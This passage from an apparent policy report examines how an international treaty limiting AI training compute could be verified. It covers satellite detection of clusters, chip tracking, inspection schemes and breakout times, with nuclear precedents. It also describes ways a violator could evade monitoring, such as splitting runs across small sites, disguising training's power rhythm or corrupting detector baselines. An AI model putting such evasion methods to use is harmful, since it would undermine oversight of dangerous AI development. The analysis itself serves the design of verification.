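The power figures assume about one kilowatt per H100, and the costs use the 2025 price of $500,000 for sixteen.

A cluster of 10,000 H100s fits in a building of about 2,000 square metres, which makes its cooling towers conspicuous. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, only 3% of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones. A cluster of 1,000 uses the same kind of chillers as a hospital. A cluster of 100 fits inside a 12-metre shipping container and has no distinctive external signs.

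Joshua Clymer, an AI safety researcher, wrote a program that picks out data centers in satellite images. It found every site above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all four smaller ones, which drew 0.5 to 3.2 megawatts. Koopmanschap and Barten base their estimate of what satellites can find mainly on this test, but warn that a single analysis cannot establish the smallest detectable site. A perfect score on a small sample also leaves the true miss rate uncertain. If a program found 30 sites out of 30, for example, that rate could still be as high as 10%.

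Electricity records offer a separate check. Most businesses use less power at night, while a cluster in constant use draws about the same amount around the clock. However, smelters, refrigerated warehouses and cryptocurrency mines also draw steady power, and the United States alone has 137 known cryptocurrency mining sites, with a combined capacity of more than 10,000 megawatts. Investigators would also need the power company's help, which a government hiding a cluster could forbid.

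False alarms would soon become a problem. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate by Pilz and Heim that the world had between 335 and 1,325 data centers above 10 megawatts in 2023, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. If investigators wrongly suspected 5% of these, they would have to visit at most 66 buildings above 10 megawatts, but 500 to 1,500 above 0.1 megawatts. MIRI's draft would let each country refuse further challenge inspections after twenty in a year.

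Outsiders can learn a lot about a large site, even in China. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* tracks Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia, which it estimates at 81,000 H100-equivalents and 170 megawatts. Builders began clearing the land in October 2023. Epoch AI inferred that the first building was running by June 2025 because the structure was finished and images showed traces of moving fans. In March 2026, it saw water vapour above that building's cooling towers but none above a second building, where a crane was still at work. By May, the second building's fans were turning and cars were parked outside.

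A coalition watching Horinger would have had twenty months' warning before any chips were running. But Huawei made no secret of the project, which began with an official ceremony. Its chips are also unusually easy to spot because they need more power for the same amount of computing. Horinger uses about 2.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, while Colossus 2, with newer Nvidia chips, uses less than 0.9. Ten megawatts could therefore run about 5,000 H100-equivalents with Huawei's chips, or nearly 12,000 with the Nvidia chips. As chips become more efficient, a site too small for satellites to recognise will hold more computing power.

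### Counting the chips nobody has placed

Purchase records can narrow the search before anyone examines photographs. Using Epoch AI's data, Koopmanschap and Barten trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them. Of the other 4.5 million, 1.12 million went to unnamed buyers in China and 3.36 million to other owners. According to Epoch AI's *FAQ*, these other owners include small cloud companies, government-backed projects, research laboratories and businesses that run their own models. Most of them are probably not hiding chips.

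Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of these chips too, leaving about a million unaccounted for. They treat this as a rough upper limit on the size of a hidden cluster. The limit is not very reassuring, because a million H100s in one cluster could perform 10²⁷ FLOP in 29 days. However, a single owner is unlikely to have all the untraced chips.

Even that limit is uncertain. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* estimates sales from company earnings, analysts' reports and press coverage, and for most of its estimates the top of the 90% interval is about twice the bottom. An error of 5% in the total would amount to a million chips. Knowing who owns the chips is not enough to locate them, because companies often build data centers abroad. Epoch AI's standard count for China also leaves out smuggled chips.

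Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI had found the sites of 15% of the world's AI chips, but that figure dates from November 2025, and Epoch AI has located many more since. At that time it covered 13 American sites with about 2.5 million of the roughly 15 million H100-equivalents delivered. By September 2026 it covered 86 sites and 44% of the world's AI computing power, according to its *AI data centers*. By December 3 the share was 46%, with a 90% interval of 30% to 79%.

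The amount of computing capacity missing from the map may still have grown. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year, which would bring the 15 million H100-equivalents to about 39 million. If 54% of those are missing from the map, that is 21 million, up from 12.5 million a year earlier. The interval is wide, so the figure could be anywhere from 8 million to 27 million.

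The sites that Epoch AI has found belong mostly to companies that announce their projects and apply for building permits, so its success is weak evidence that anyone could find a cluster built by a government that does neither. Epoch AI also concentrates on large, recent sites and says that it misses many below 100 megawatts. An intelligence agency with better satellites, intercepted messages and informants could presumably find more.

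The map is weakest in China. About 10% of the AI computing power sold since 2022 has ended up there, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, but Globaia's *The Build-out* counts only three Chinese sites among the 86. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats figures for Chinese computing power as lower bounds because the available data are limited. By contrast, five American companies own 71% of the world's AI computing power, and they publish accounts and file permits. Beijing can therefore learn much more from public records about American clusters than Washington can about Chinese ones. The United States would need detailed declarations and inspections to learn as much about China's clusters.

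### When a government tries to hide one

Koopmanschap and Barten expect investigators to find most clusters of 10,000 H100-equivalents or more if no one tries to conceal them. If a government is actively hiding clusters, they cannot rule out secret ones of 10,000 to 100,000, though they think one of 100,000 would be difficult to conceal. To hide a cluster, a state can generate its own electricity, build underground or make the site look like something else. Cooling fans outside a building are the most useful visual sign, but some commercial buildings already have no obvious ones. Epoch AI notes that this is true of Amazon's standard data center, which can hold tens of thousands of AI chips.

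Other methods fill only some of the gaps. Drones and aircraft can photograph the sides of a building, but a government can close its airspace. Ground sensors can pick up vibrations from an underground site, but only if someone already suspects the site and can get near it. Intercepted communications may reveal little, because most of a training run's data traffic stays inside the cluster. Combining methods helps when they fail for different reasons. For example, a building that looks ordinary may still use a suspicious amount of power.

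*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes methods that need little or no access to a suspected country from those that need its approval. A government hiding a cluster would probably withhold or at least delay that approval. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) finds that, even under deliberately pessimistic assumptions, states could verify rules on AI development in data centers within a few years if they made a serious effort. But part of its plan is to install checking equipment in data centers, which inspectors can do only at sites they know about.

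How much a hidden cluster matters depends on the treaty's ceiling. An H100 at 40% utilisation performs about 1.26 × 10²² FLOP in a year, so a violator willing to wait that long would need the following number of chips:

| Ceiling on training | Draft that uses it | Chips needed to reach it in a year | Could satellites find the cluster if nobody hid it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | Scher and colleagues | 79 | No |
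| 10²⁵ FLOP | Al Ramiah and colleagues (example) | 790 | Probably not |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | None of those compared above | 7,900 | Borderline |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | *A Narrow Path*, *Keep the Future Human* | 79,000 | Yes |

A coalition could therefore enforce a ceiling of 10²⁷ FLOP partly by using satellites. At MIRI's ceiling, satellites would be nearly useless for finding the smallest violators, and the coalition would have to rely on chip records, informants and luck. Its chances would be much better if it had tracked chips for several years before the treaty began, because it could then ask each owner to show it their chips.

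### Better algorithms help small clusters

Any ceiling also becomes easier to evade as training methods improve. Scher and colleagues assume a threefold improvement each year. At that rate, a violator who needs about 1,000 H100s today to train a model at MIRI's ceiling within a month could match it with ten about 4.2 years from now. The cluster's power use would fall from that of a hospital to that of a few homes.

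The same arithmetic applies to a treaty with a higher compute limit. If a dangerous system takes 10²⁷ FLOP today, building one in a year requires 79,000 chips. After 2.1 years it would require 7,900 chips, which is about the smallest cluster that satellites can identify, and after another 2.1 years it would require 790. The coalition would therefore have roughly two years before satellites stopped being reliable, even if nobody tried to hide a cluster.

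*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the computing needed for a given level of performance had halved about every eight months, with a range of five to fourteen. At those rates, a hundredfold fall would take 2.8 to 7.8 years. The paper's data end in 2023, before AI systems did much of the research at the leading companies, so progress may be faster now.

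Small clusters may benefit less than these averages suggest. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) found that most of the measured gains came from changes that help large training runs much more than small ones. If that continues, someone with sixteen chips would catch up more slowly than the threefold rate implies. That would help enforcement, but basing a treaty on it would be risky, since the next important discovery might work well at small scale.

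Hidden chips also wear out, and a violator could not replace them if the coalition had secured the supply. But if a tenth of the chips broke each year while algorithms improved threefold, the hidden cluster would still become 2.7 times as useful every year.

MIRI's research ban is meant to slow this process. If the ban cut the yearly improvement from threefold to 1.5-fold, a hundredfold fall would take more than eleven years instead of about four. Nobody has tested whether a ban could slow it that much.

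### Splitting a run between distant sites

A violator might also divide one training run among several smaller buildings. Chips in an ordinary cluster exchange data constantly, which is difficult over long distances. To reduce the traffic, each site can train its own copy of the model for a while and send only its accumulated changes to the others. The sites then combine the changes and resume training from the same updated model.

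Developers have already trained models across distant sites on a modest scale. In 2024 Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters, on machines spread over three continents. The run took about 6 × 10²² FLOP, six times the level at which MIRI's agreement would require advance approval, though well below its ceiling. Large companies still prefer a few big sites. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* points out that we can infer little from this preference about what a cheater would do, because a ban would give violators a reason to spread out. It concludes that inspectors may have to monitor even fairly small data centers, since several with around 5,000 chips each could carry out a large run together.

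Twenty such sites would have 100,000 chips, enough for 10²⁶ FLOP in about a month, plus some time lost to the long-distance links. With H100s, each site would draw about 5 megawatts, less than any site that Clymer's program reliably found.

However, splitting a cluster gives investigators more chances. If they have a probability *d* of finding each of *n* sites, and the sites are independent, their chance of finding at least one is:

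1 − (1 − *d*)ⁿ

If investigators had an independent 10% chance of finding each of twenty sites, they would find at least one 88% of the time. In reality, the chances would not be independent. If all the sites used the same effective disguise, investigators might miss every one, but finding one site could lead them to the rest through shared suppliers, staff and payments. Spreading a cluster across more sites would reduce what satellites could see, but the violator would have to trust more people.

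### Insiders and the Soviet bioweapons program

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* expects whistleblower programs and interviews to be effective because people who work on a secret project can reveal things that photographs don't show. These methods can take a very long time to work, and the best-known example of this is the Soviet bioweapons program.

Biopreparat posed as a civilian drug and vaccine enterprise while running much of the Soviet biological weapons program, in violation of a ban that took effect in 1975. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. American officials suspected a weapons accident, while the Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. Western governments did not learn the program's scale until October 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad,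 defected to Britain.

A rough calculation shows how rare such defections were. If Biopreparat employed about 30,000 people for the 14 years before Pasechnik left, its staff worked 420,000 person-years before one of them gave the West a full account. At that rate, the chance that any insider would expose a secret AI project with 1,000 employees would be less than 0.3% a year.

That is probably too pessimistic for most countries today. Soviet citizens could rarely travel, the secret police watched the scientists, and many employees knew only their own part of the work. AI engineers often have friends and former colleagues abroad, and foreign companies would gladly hire them. But a government that wanted to hide a cluster could restrict its engineers' travel, as North Korea already does for all its citizens.

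Pasechnik's defection did not end the program either. American and British experts visited four Biopreparat sites in January 1991, but their hosts kept them out of some areas and denied that the work was for weapons. Inspectors enforcing a chip treaty would have an advantage, because they could count the machines once they reached the right building. A fermenter can make vaccines or weapons, so finding one is much weaker evidence of a violation.

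Other secret programs came to light sooner. In 2002 an Iranian opposition group announced that Iran was building a nuclear site at Natanz, before the enrichment plant there started operating. In 2009 the United States, Britain and France revealed a second enrichment plant, built into a mountain at Fordow, about two years before it began enriching uranium. These plants took years to build and equip, which gave intelligence agencies and informants time to find them.

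Purchase records helped to expose Iraq's bioweapons program. In the 1990s, United Nations inspectors found that Iraq had imported many tonnes of growth medium, the nutrient mixture used to culture bacteria, far more than its hospitals could have needed. Iraq admitted in July 1995 that it had made biological agents, but it admitted to putting them into weapons only after Hussein Kamel, who had run its weapons programs, fled to Jordan in August.

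Iraq's missing growth medium resembles a shipment of AI chips that no known data center could use. But these examples are a poor guide to how often secrecy fails. They leave out every program that nobody has exposed, and the inspectors in Iraq had unusual powers because the country had just lost a war.

A cluster of 100,000 chips is more like Natanz, Iran's uranium enrichment site, than Biopreparat, the Soviet bioweapons program, because it needs rare equipment from a few suppliers, a large building and a great deal of power. A cluster of 100 chips is more like a small bioweapons laboratory, since its building and power use look ordinary and only a few people need to know its purpose.

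A coalition could offer engineers asylum and large rewards, and protect their families where possible. It would need to reach them while the cluster was still under construction, because deciding to defect and getting out of the country can take months or years, and a large cluster could finish its training run in that time.

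## Checking what declared clusters are doing

Suppose a state has declared a data center with 100,000 H100-equivalents, and inspectors have counted every chip. The treaty lets the owner answer customers' questions with existing models, train small models and run weather simulations, but it bans any training run above 10²⁵ FLOP. Inspectors can't tell these uses apart by looking at the racks, because training a model and using one (inference) involve the same simple arithmetic on the same chips. Only the code and data differ, and the owner has good reasons to keep those secret.

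Koopmanschap and Barten point out that inspectors can always have the power cut if other checks fail. But an idle data center is expensive, so researchers have looked for ways to check one while it runs.

### Shavit's snapshots

Several later designs build on a scheme that Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed. It uses the model's weights, the long list of numbers that training adjusts. The weights change at every step, so a copy of them from a random moment acts as a fingerprint of the run up to that point. The scheme has five steps:

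1. At random moments, about once every ten days, software built into each chip briefly pauses the work and copies the part of the model in the chip's memory. The owner stores the copy. The chip keeps a hash, a short code calculated from the copy. Anyone who has the copy can recalculate the hash, but nobody can work backwards from the hash to the copy.
2. The owner keeps a transcript of every training run, with the data in order, the settings, and copies of the whole model at regular intervals. Inspectors receive only hashes of the transcript.
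3. Inspectors pick chips at random, check their serial numbers, look for signs of tampering and read the stored hashes.
4. For each hash, the owner must produce the matching transcript inside a "trusted cluster", a small set of chips that both sides have vetted and cut off from outside networks.
5. The trusted cluster repeats a few stretches of the run, each from one saved copy of the model to the next. The results should nearly match the owner's (small hardware errors rule out a perfect match). Inspectors can then work out how many FLOP the run used.

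An owner who can't produce a matching transcript fails the inspection.

The number of chips to inspect depends on how thinly the owner spreads an illegal run. Over a full year, a run of 10²⁵ FLOP needs only about 314 H100s at full speed, or 0.31% of the site. Each of them has a 95% chance of saving at least one snapshot in a month, so a randomly chosen chip has about a 0.3% chance of exposing the run. Shavit wanted inspectors to have a 90% chance of catching it:

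1 − (1 − 0.003)ⁿ = 0.9

This gives roughly 770 chips a year, or 63 a month. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP would use more chips, so inspectors would need to check only about 75 a year. At MIRI's ceiling of 10²⁴, the same formula gives about 7,600. Shavit assumes that one inspector can check at least 1,000 chips a year, so even the strictest of these limits would take about eight inspectors at this site. (Strictly, the 90% applies to a run of twice the limit, because snapshots from the first half look like a legal run.)

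Shavit estimated that inspecting the whole world would take 232 inspectors, assuming 10 million chips each three times as fast as an H100, or 30 million H100-equivalents. The world probably has more than that now, around 39 million H100-equivalents, which would raise the number of inspectors to about 300. For comparison, the International Atomic Energy Agency had 280 inspectors in 2021.

The scheme is much weaker on speed. If the owner used all 100,000 chips for three days past the limit, about a quarter of them would save an incriminating snapshot, and checking eight chips would give inspectors a 90% chance of finding one. But Shavit designed the scheme to catch a run within 30 days of its end. That may deter a company that fears prosecution, but a government that wanted the finished model badly enough might not mind if inspectors found out a month later. Inspectors could get an earlier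 warning by using a lower threshold and sampling continuously, but this would require many more inspections.

Shavit presented the scheme as an outline with open problems. The hardest is telling a true transcript from a clever forgery. Nobody has a proven way to do this, and researchers have fooled earlier versions of the re-running test. Chips also do work unrelated to AI, which the built-in software can't reliably distinguish from training, so Shavit would exempt some chips at first. Many older chips lack the security features the scheme needs. The scheme also adds overhead, since every pause slows the cluster and each saved copy of a large model can fill terabytes of storage. Shavit gives no firm figure for the total overhead, but thinks owners would accept 1% much more readily than 20%.

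*Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes a method that re-runs sampled blocks of training inside a sealed-off part of a processor and compares the results with hashes recorded during the original run.

### Layers of checks

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes six methods that work largely independently, because any single method might fail. Three are technical and use security features inside the chips, devices that record network traffic, and sensors that measure physical signals such as power use. The other three rely on people: whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and ordinary intelligence work. Baker and colleagues think that each method, once complete, could verify compliance without the others. They warn that owners could probably get around the technical methods until researchers make substantial progress.

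| Method | State in late 2026 | Time its proponents expected |
|---|---|---|
| Counting chips and checking serial numbers | Available | Under 1 year |
| Interviews and whistleblower programs | Available | Little preparation |
| Joint control of entrances and exits | Has a precedent in arms control | Under 2 years |
| Limits on network links | Needs small changes to existing equipment | Under 1 year |
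| Recognising work by its power use | Demonstrated on one chip | Under 2 years |
| Recording network traffic | Design, with a pilot under construction | A few months for a demonstration device |
| Re-running samples of declared work | Pilot under construction | 1 to 5 years |
| Security features inside chips | On sale, but not ready for large runs | Several years for new features |
| Secure processor in a sealed case | Proposal | 2 to 5 years |

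Most of the estimates in years come from *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (November 2024), so some of those periods have already passed. The hopeful forecast for data centers in *Verification for International AI Governance* depends on five years of serious effort, which has hardly begun. Perrigo (2026), in *The People Building a Way to Slow Down the AI Race*, reports that a small group of engineers is working on the technology.

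### People and cameras

The simplest methods are the closest to ready. Inspectors can count chips, install cameras, and share control of the doors so that no chip leaves unnoticed. They can also live near the site, as inspectors have done in arms control. From 1988, American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk and checked what came out of its gates, while Soviet inspectors did the same in Magna, Utah.

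A camera can show that nobody has moved a chip or changed a cable, but not what the chip is calculating. Nvidia's remote location tool can't show that either. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate that such checks are accurate to about 20 miles at best, so they also wouldn't detect a chip being moved to the building next door.

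Resident inspectors could read the code that the chips run. They could also interview engineers separately and compare their accounts. Both methods need little new equipment, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* makes the general point that more access can make up for immature technology. But few governments would let a rival read the code of their most advanced models, and Baker and colleagues consider the value of interviews uncertain because it depends on how well the staff can lie.

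### Limits on network links

Inspectors can also make large training runs impractical, which removes the need to recognise them. Chips training a model together constantly exchange updates to its weights, often hundreds of billions of numbers at a time, while an answer to a customer is usually a few thousand characters of text. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* therefore suggests dividing the site's chips into pods of perhaps 128, with fast links inside each pod and only slow links to anything outside it.

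The site would have about 780 such pods. At 40% utilisation, a single pod would need more than six years to reach 10²⁵ FLOP. But it could reach MIRI's ceiling of 10²⁴ in seven and a half months, so a treaty with that ceiling would need smaller pods or additional checks.

This method requires no access to the owner's code, and inspectors can check the wiring by eye. However, slow links might also prevent customers from using models that handle images or video. The method would lose its value if developers learned to train large models well over slow connections, which they have already done on a modest scale.

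### Listening to the power supply

The most concrete results of 2026 come from power measurements. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) clamped a sensor around the supply cable of one Nvidia H200. He recorded the current while the chip did permitted work, and trained a program to recognise that pattern and raise an alarm at anything else. During a test day, he hid bursts of training, lasting from 5 seconds to 4 minutes, among ordinary use of a model. The program caught all 188 bursts that he scored, with a median delay of three seconds.

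The sensor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. That is excellent for one chip, but at that rate 100,000 chips with a sensor each would produce about 11,000 false alarms an hour. The test was also too short to measure the rate precisely. An alarm shows only that the chip did something the owner had not declared, which could be harmless work such as a weather simulation.

Kimpson used a very small model and did not test the detector against an owner who adapted to it. The method also depends on untampered recordings of permitted work, because someone who corrupted them could stop the alarm from working without any outward sign. Inspectors would have to supervise the recordings and regularly test the system with known training runs.

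Other researchers have built programs that recognise AI training directly. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, identified it from a chip's electrical current with 97% accuracy. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, reached 98% using measurements that chips already report. In the worst case, disguising the training cut detection to 43%.

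A single power meter for the whole building would avoid the need for 100,000 sensors. Large training runs alternate between calculation and communication about once a second, so the building's power use rises and falls in a regular rhythm. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a program designed to follow that rhythm even when it drifts. In simulations, the program found at least 96% of training runs that nobody tried to hide, with a false alarm rate of 1%. Against the best disguise tested, it caught at least 87% of runs within a day.

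In small experiments, hiding the beat also increased the computing needed to reach the same result by 93% to 267%. If that held for large models, a run that normally takes this site three days would take six to eleven days. Nobody has yet tested the program on the power supply of a real data center.

Power draw is a much weaker guide to the amount of computing than to its type, because the energy an operation uses varies with the numbers and formats involved. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, measured this on an older Nvidia chip, the A100. Using power alone, they could not rule out hidden work equal to 116% of the chip's declared capacity. (The figure can exceed 100% because the hidden work might use a faster number format.) When inspectors could also re-run the declared work and impose other restrictions, the amount they could not rule out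 fell to 5.9%.

At our site, 5.9% equals 5,900 chips running at full speed. They could reach 10²⁵ FLOP in about 20 days and 10²⁶ in six and a half months. Even the best case in that study would therefore be too imprecise to enforce a ceiling of 10²⁵ FLOP, so inspectors would need other methods as well.

### Recording the traffic

Network taps copy the data passing through a cable. Engineers can add them to existing data centers, on the links to the outside world or between chips. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a device designed for the outside links of a site with about 100,000 chips.

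The device hashes everything that enters or leaves, and inspectors receive only the hashes. Later, they can pick some of the hashes and ask the owner to show, in a secure facility, that the original data match the declared work. If the owner had misreported one record in a thousand, 3,200 random checks would reveal it 96% of the time. An optical splitter lets the owner see everything the inspectors receive, so neither side has to trust a processor the other made.

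These taps would make it hard to send a secretly trained model out of the building through the cables, but they would not stop the training. That protection matters less if the owner plans to expel the inspectors and use the model on site. Taps on the internal links could show the training itself, but they would have to handle far more data.

Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. In *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, Amodo, the hardware engineering company that hosted the chip in Kimpson's experiment, describes a pilot that combines network taps with re-running on a rack of H200s. A working rack would be far smaller than our site, but it would be the first chance to see whether the parts work together.

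### Security inside the chips

Some AI chips, including the H100, already have a feature called confidential computing, which shields code and data even from the machine's owner and can certify which program is running. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds this feature better suited to checking a single chip than to certifying a full training run across a large cluster.

A more ambitious proposal, flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (FlexHEG), would put a separate secure processor next to the AI chip, inside a case that destroys the chip if someone opens it. The processor could log the chip's work, limit which other chips it talks to, or stop it when a licence expires. Engineers could fit this to existing chips, perhaps within two years for the simplest version. Building the same security into new chips would take longer.

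The main obstacle is that China and the United States would each suspect a hidden back door in the other's chips. *Verification for International AI Governance* notes that nobody can check the full structure of a finished advanced chip without destroying it. It favors devices outside the chip, which the two sides could build together with older and simpler technology, possibly within several months.

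### What inspectors might learn

All of these methods give outsiders some information about the site. Model weights are especially sensitive because they may have cost billions of dollars to develop, and an inspector could copy the file, perhaps without the owner ever knowing. Some data centers also run intelligence or military work. Even a power meter can reveal more than its installers intend, since researchers have worked out the design of a model from the magnetic field around a chip.

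The proposed remedies aim to answer inspectors' questions without showing them the underlying data. The hashes in Shavit's scheme and in Cankaya's device let an owner commit to a record without revealing it. *Verification for International AI Governance* proposes checking the record in a neutral data center that rival states would build and guard together. An agreed program there would test the owner's data and release only the result.

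A neutral data center would tempt spies, because one who got in might reach the best models of several countries. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026) suggests that each side instead bring hardware it trusts, run the same check, and compare the results under controlled conditions. Shavit would let owners remove the storage drives and send selected chips to a neutral inspection site, so that no inspector has to enter their building. Inspectors who do enter could live on site and have limited contact with their own governments.

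*AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) argues that such tools could make rules on AI credible without exposing secrets. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) is more sceptical. It predicts that better AI analysis will help inspectors detect violations but also infer secrets from harmless-looking records, so owners will want to release less. Domestic opponents of the treaty can then point to the remaining uncertainty and demand more access.

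Harack's case is stronger for commercial models. A company mainly wants to stop others from copying its weights, and hashes can do that. A military may also want to hide how much computing it uses and when, and hashes do not hide this from inspectors who also have a power meter. Governments could reduce this conflict between secrecy and inspection by keeping military work out of large AI data centers, as *Verification for International AI Governance* recommends, but they would have to start before they had put much secret work there.

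### Three inspections or seven

A disagreement about access helped prevent a complete ban on nuclear tests. In early 1963 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year on Soviet soil, and the United States asked for seven. The Americans wanted to visit suspicious sites because seismographs could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake. The Soviet government saw each visit as a chance to spy.

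According to Daley, each number reflected how much doubt a government would accept, not a technical calculation. The difference between them may have mattered little. For example, if seismographs had picked up 100 doubtful tremors a year and inspectors had chosen among them at random, three visits would have had a 3% chance of finding a single secret test, and seven visits a 7% chance. Good intelligence would have improved both figures.

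The two governments also disagreed about inspection procedures and treaty language. They left underground tests out of the treaty they signed that year, and went on to carry out more than a thousand of them. The treaty still ended their atmospheric tests, which had spread radioactive fallout around the world.

Negotiators on AI might be tempted by a similar compromise that lets inspectors enter commercial data centers but not military ones. The two countries could then move their largest training runs to military sites, just as they moved their nuclear tests underground under the test ban, and the treaty would do little about the danger it was meant to prevent.

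The two sides could compromise more easily on how many chips to check than on how many earthquakes to inspect, because once inspectors are inside a data center, checking 700 chips is not much more intrusive than checking 300. They would probably argue more about the kind of access, such as whether inspectors may read code or place sensors on the internal links. In *Trust, but P(verify)*, Panda (2026) concludes from nuclear arms control that negotiators should avoid planning for the worst case and should prepare the technical work before a political opening appears. With that work done, a government that already knew a power meter worked might not insist on seeing the code.

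### If the owner expels the inspectors

All these checks depend on the owner letting them continue. If the owner orders the inspectors out and cuts the cameras, other governments will know at once that something is wrong, but they will have only the breakout time to respond.

The site performs about 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP a day at 40% utilisation, so it would reach 10²⁵ FLOP in three days and 10²⁶ in 29. The table shows how much training the owner could finish within each of several possible response times.

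| Response | Days after the expulsion | FLOP by then |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency order to reopen the site within 24 hours | 1 | 3.5 × 10²⁴ |
| Full complaint and inspection under MIRI's draft | 6 | 2 × 10²⁵ |
| Referral to the Security Council, at the speed of the North Korean case | 43 | 1.5 × 10²⁶ |
| Sanctions that take a year to work | 365 | 1.3 × 10²⁷ |

North Korea expelled the International Atomic Energy Agency's inspectors at the end of December 2002, and the agency's board referred the case to the Security Council on February 12. North Korea did not test its first bomb until October 2006, so other governments had more than three years to negotiate, though they failed. On the same schedule, an owner of 100,000 AI chips who started a run of 10²⁶ FLOP when the inspectors left could have finished it two weeks before the referral.

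These are minimum times, because engineers would also have to switch the cluster from serving customers to training, prepare the data and deal with the failures that interrupt most large runs. If inspectors had divided the site into pods, workers would have to install fast links between them, which might add days or weeks.

An owner could also shorten the breakout time by partly training a model before breaking the treaty. If the ceiling were 10²⁶ FLOP and the owner had legally trained a model with 9 × 10²⁵, it could expel the inspectors and pass the ceiling three days later. To calculate breakout time, inspectors therefore need to know which partly trained models a site holds as well as how many chips it has.

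### Switching off, dismantling or moving the chips

A coalition could demand that owners switch off their clusters and let inspectors seal them. David (in Somerville) (2026), in *Recent work on AI workload verification*, thinks a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting data centers down, because the tools for checking them are not ready. He thinks better tools would mainly allow the data centers to restart. Governments could therefore begin a treaty without finished verification technology, but they would give up much useful AI until the technology was ready.

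Switching off the chips makes cheating easy to notice, since a sealed building should draw almost no power. But it adds little breakout time, because an owner who has expelled the inspectors can break the seals and restore the electricity, probably within hours or days.

Expiring licences would stop chips faster than any council could act, if engineers could make them secure. Suppose each chip needed a new licence for every day of work. After an expulsion, 100,000 chips could finish at most about 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP before they stopped. But the chips would have to resist a government with unlimited time and physical access, and nobody has shown that any can. Whoever issued the licences could also shut down a rival's hospitals or banks, not just its AI research. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any such shutdown.

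Removing chips adds the most time. The negotiators of the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran aimed for a breakout time of about a year. A coalition that wanted a year's warning would have to limit the site to about 7,900 chips if the ceiling were 10²⁶ FLOP, or 790 if it were 10²⁵. The owner would have to destroy, store or move more than 90,000 chips, worth almost $3 billion. If the coalition controlled new production, the owner could not quickly replace them.

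The owner would lose less if it moved the chips to data centers in several other countries and used them over the internet. Each site would have a longer breakout time, and expelling inspectors from one country would not stop inspections in the others. Ordinary customers might hardly notice, but an army or intelligence service would have to trust its work to data centers abroad.

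## Strikes and sabotage against nuclear programs

If an owner expels the inspectors and sanctions would take too long, a coalition may turn to force. Several governments have attacked nuclear programs, though none has bombed a data center to stop a training run. Yudkowsky named the attack on Iraq's Osirak reactor as his precedent.

Attackers of nuclear programs have aimed mostly at reactors and centrifuges, because these produce the plutonium or highly enriched uranium that a nuclear weapon needs. A reactor produces plutonium as it runs. Centrifuges spin uranium gas to raise the share of the rare isotope that sustains a chain reaction, from 0.7% in natural uranium to about 90% in a typical uranium bomb.

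| Episode | Who acted, and on what authority | What they destroyed | Delay | What the target did next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Osirak, 1981 | Israel, claiming self-defence | One unfinished reactor | Disputed | Began a secret weapons program |
| Iraq, 1991–1998 | A coalition and UN inspectors, under Security Council resolutions; the United States and Britain alone in 1998 | Nearly the whole nuclear program | Iraq never restarted it | Kept inspectors out for four years after the 1998 bombing |
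| Stuxnet, about 2009–2010 | Probably the United States and Israel, in secret | About 1,000 centrifuges | Months to two years | Replaced the machines and added more |
| Iran, June 2025 | Israel and the United States, without Security Council approval | Nearly 22,000 centrifuges and the plants that supplied them | About six months | Barred inspectors from the bombed sites |
| Iran, from February 2026 | Israel and the United States, without Security Council approval | More supporting plants, but mainly military targets | No further delay by May, by US estimates | Allowed inspections only at one power station |

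### Osirak and the dispute over what it achieved

On June 7, 1981, Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a research reactor that French companies were building near Baghdad. The raid killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French engineer. Israel struck before the reactor held fuel, because bombing it later could have spread radioactive material over the city. The Security Council, including the United States, unanimously condemned the attack. In 1991, after the Gulf War, US defense secretary Dick Cheney thanked the general who had commanded Israel's air force during the raid.

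Cheney's thanks reflect the usual case for the raid. Iraq had bought a reactor that could make plutonium, and France did not rebuild it after the raid. Supporters argue that without the raid, Saddam Hussein might have had a bomb when he invaded Kuwait in 1990.

Sceptics doubt that Osirak would have led to a bomb. They argue that its design was poorly suited to making plutonium and that Iraq depended on France for fuel. International inspectors and French technicians would have visited or worked at the site, and France would probably have cut off the fuel if either group had caught Iraq diverting material.

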